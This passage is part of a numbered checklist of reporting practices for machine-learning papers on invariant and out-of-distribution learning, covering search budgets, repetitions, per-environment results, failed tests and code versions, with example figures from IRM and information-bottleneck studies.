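8. **Search budget.** Give the number of settings tried for each method, including settings that the authors abandoned in early experiments. If the authors reuse hyperparameters from an earlier paper, they should say how extensive that paper's search was. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the new method won because its authors searched harder.

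9. **Repetitions.** Give their number, list which random choices were new each time, and say whether ± means a standard deviation or a standard error. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's tests with five environments, IRM has an error of 0.23 ± 0.22 on the small-margin problem and 0.38 ± 0.17 on the scrambled version. If these are standard deviations over 50 repetitions, the difference is nearly four standard errors. Over five repetitions it would be just over one, and if the figures are already standard errors, it is about half of one. It's also worth publishing the individual scores. In the information-bottleneck paper, IRM scored 18.5 ± 10.2 on a task based on the COCO photographs and ERM scored 22.7 ± 1.0. The larger spread suggests that IRM failed badly in some runs but not in others, which the average hides.

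10. **Results for each environment.** An average can hide a single bad environment, and it gives readers less to check. With only the oracle's average error of 10.42 on the first unit test, a reader could have blamed the whole mismatch on a different scaling of the target. The separate errors rule this out because their ratios are wrong too.

11. **Failed tests.** Report every test that the authors ran, including those outside the method's assumptions, because failures show users where not to apply it. The information-bottleneck paper does this for two versions of coloured MNIST. On one, IB-ERM scored 71.8% and ERM 60.3%, which looks like a clear success. On the other, IB-ERM scored 50.2% and IRM 67.0%, so the bottleneck penalty can't always replace the invariance penalty.

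12. **Code.** Release the code that generates the data and the tables, and identify the exact version used for the paper. The two studies that disagreed about ERM on the cow problem both used the published unit-test code, but one cites a 2020 version of the tests and the other cites the 2021 paper. Version identifiers would let a reader find out whether the code had changed in between.
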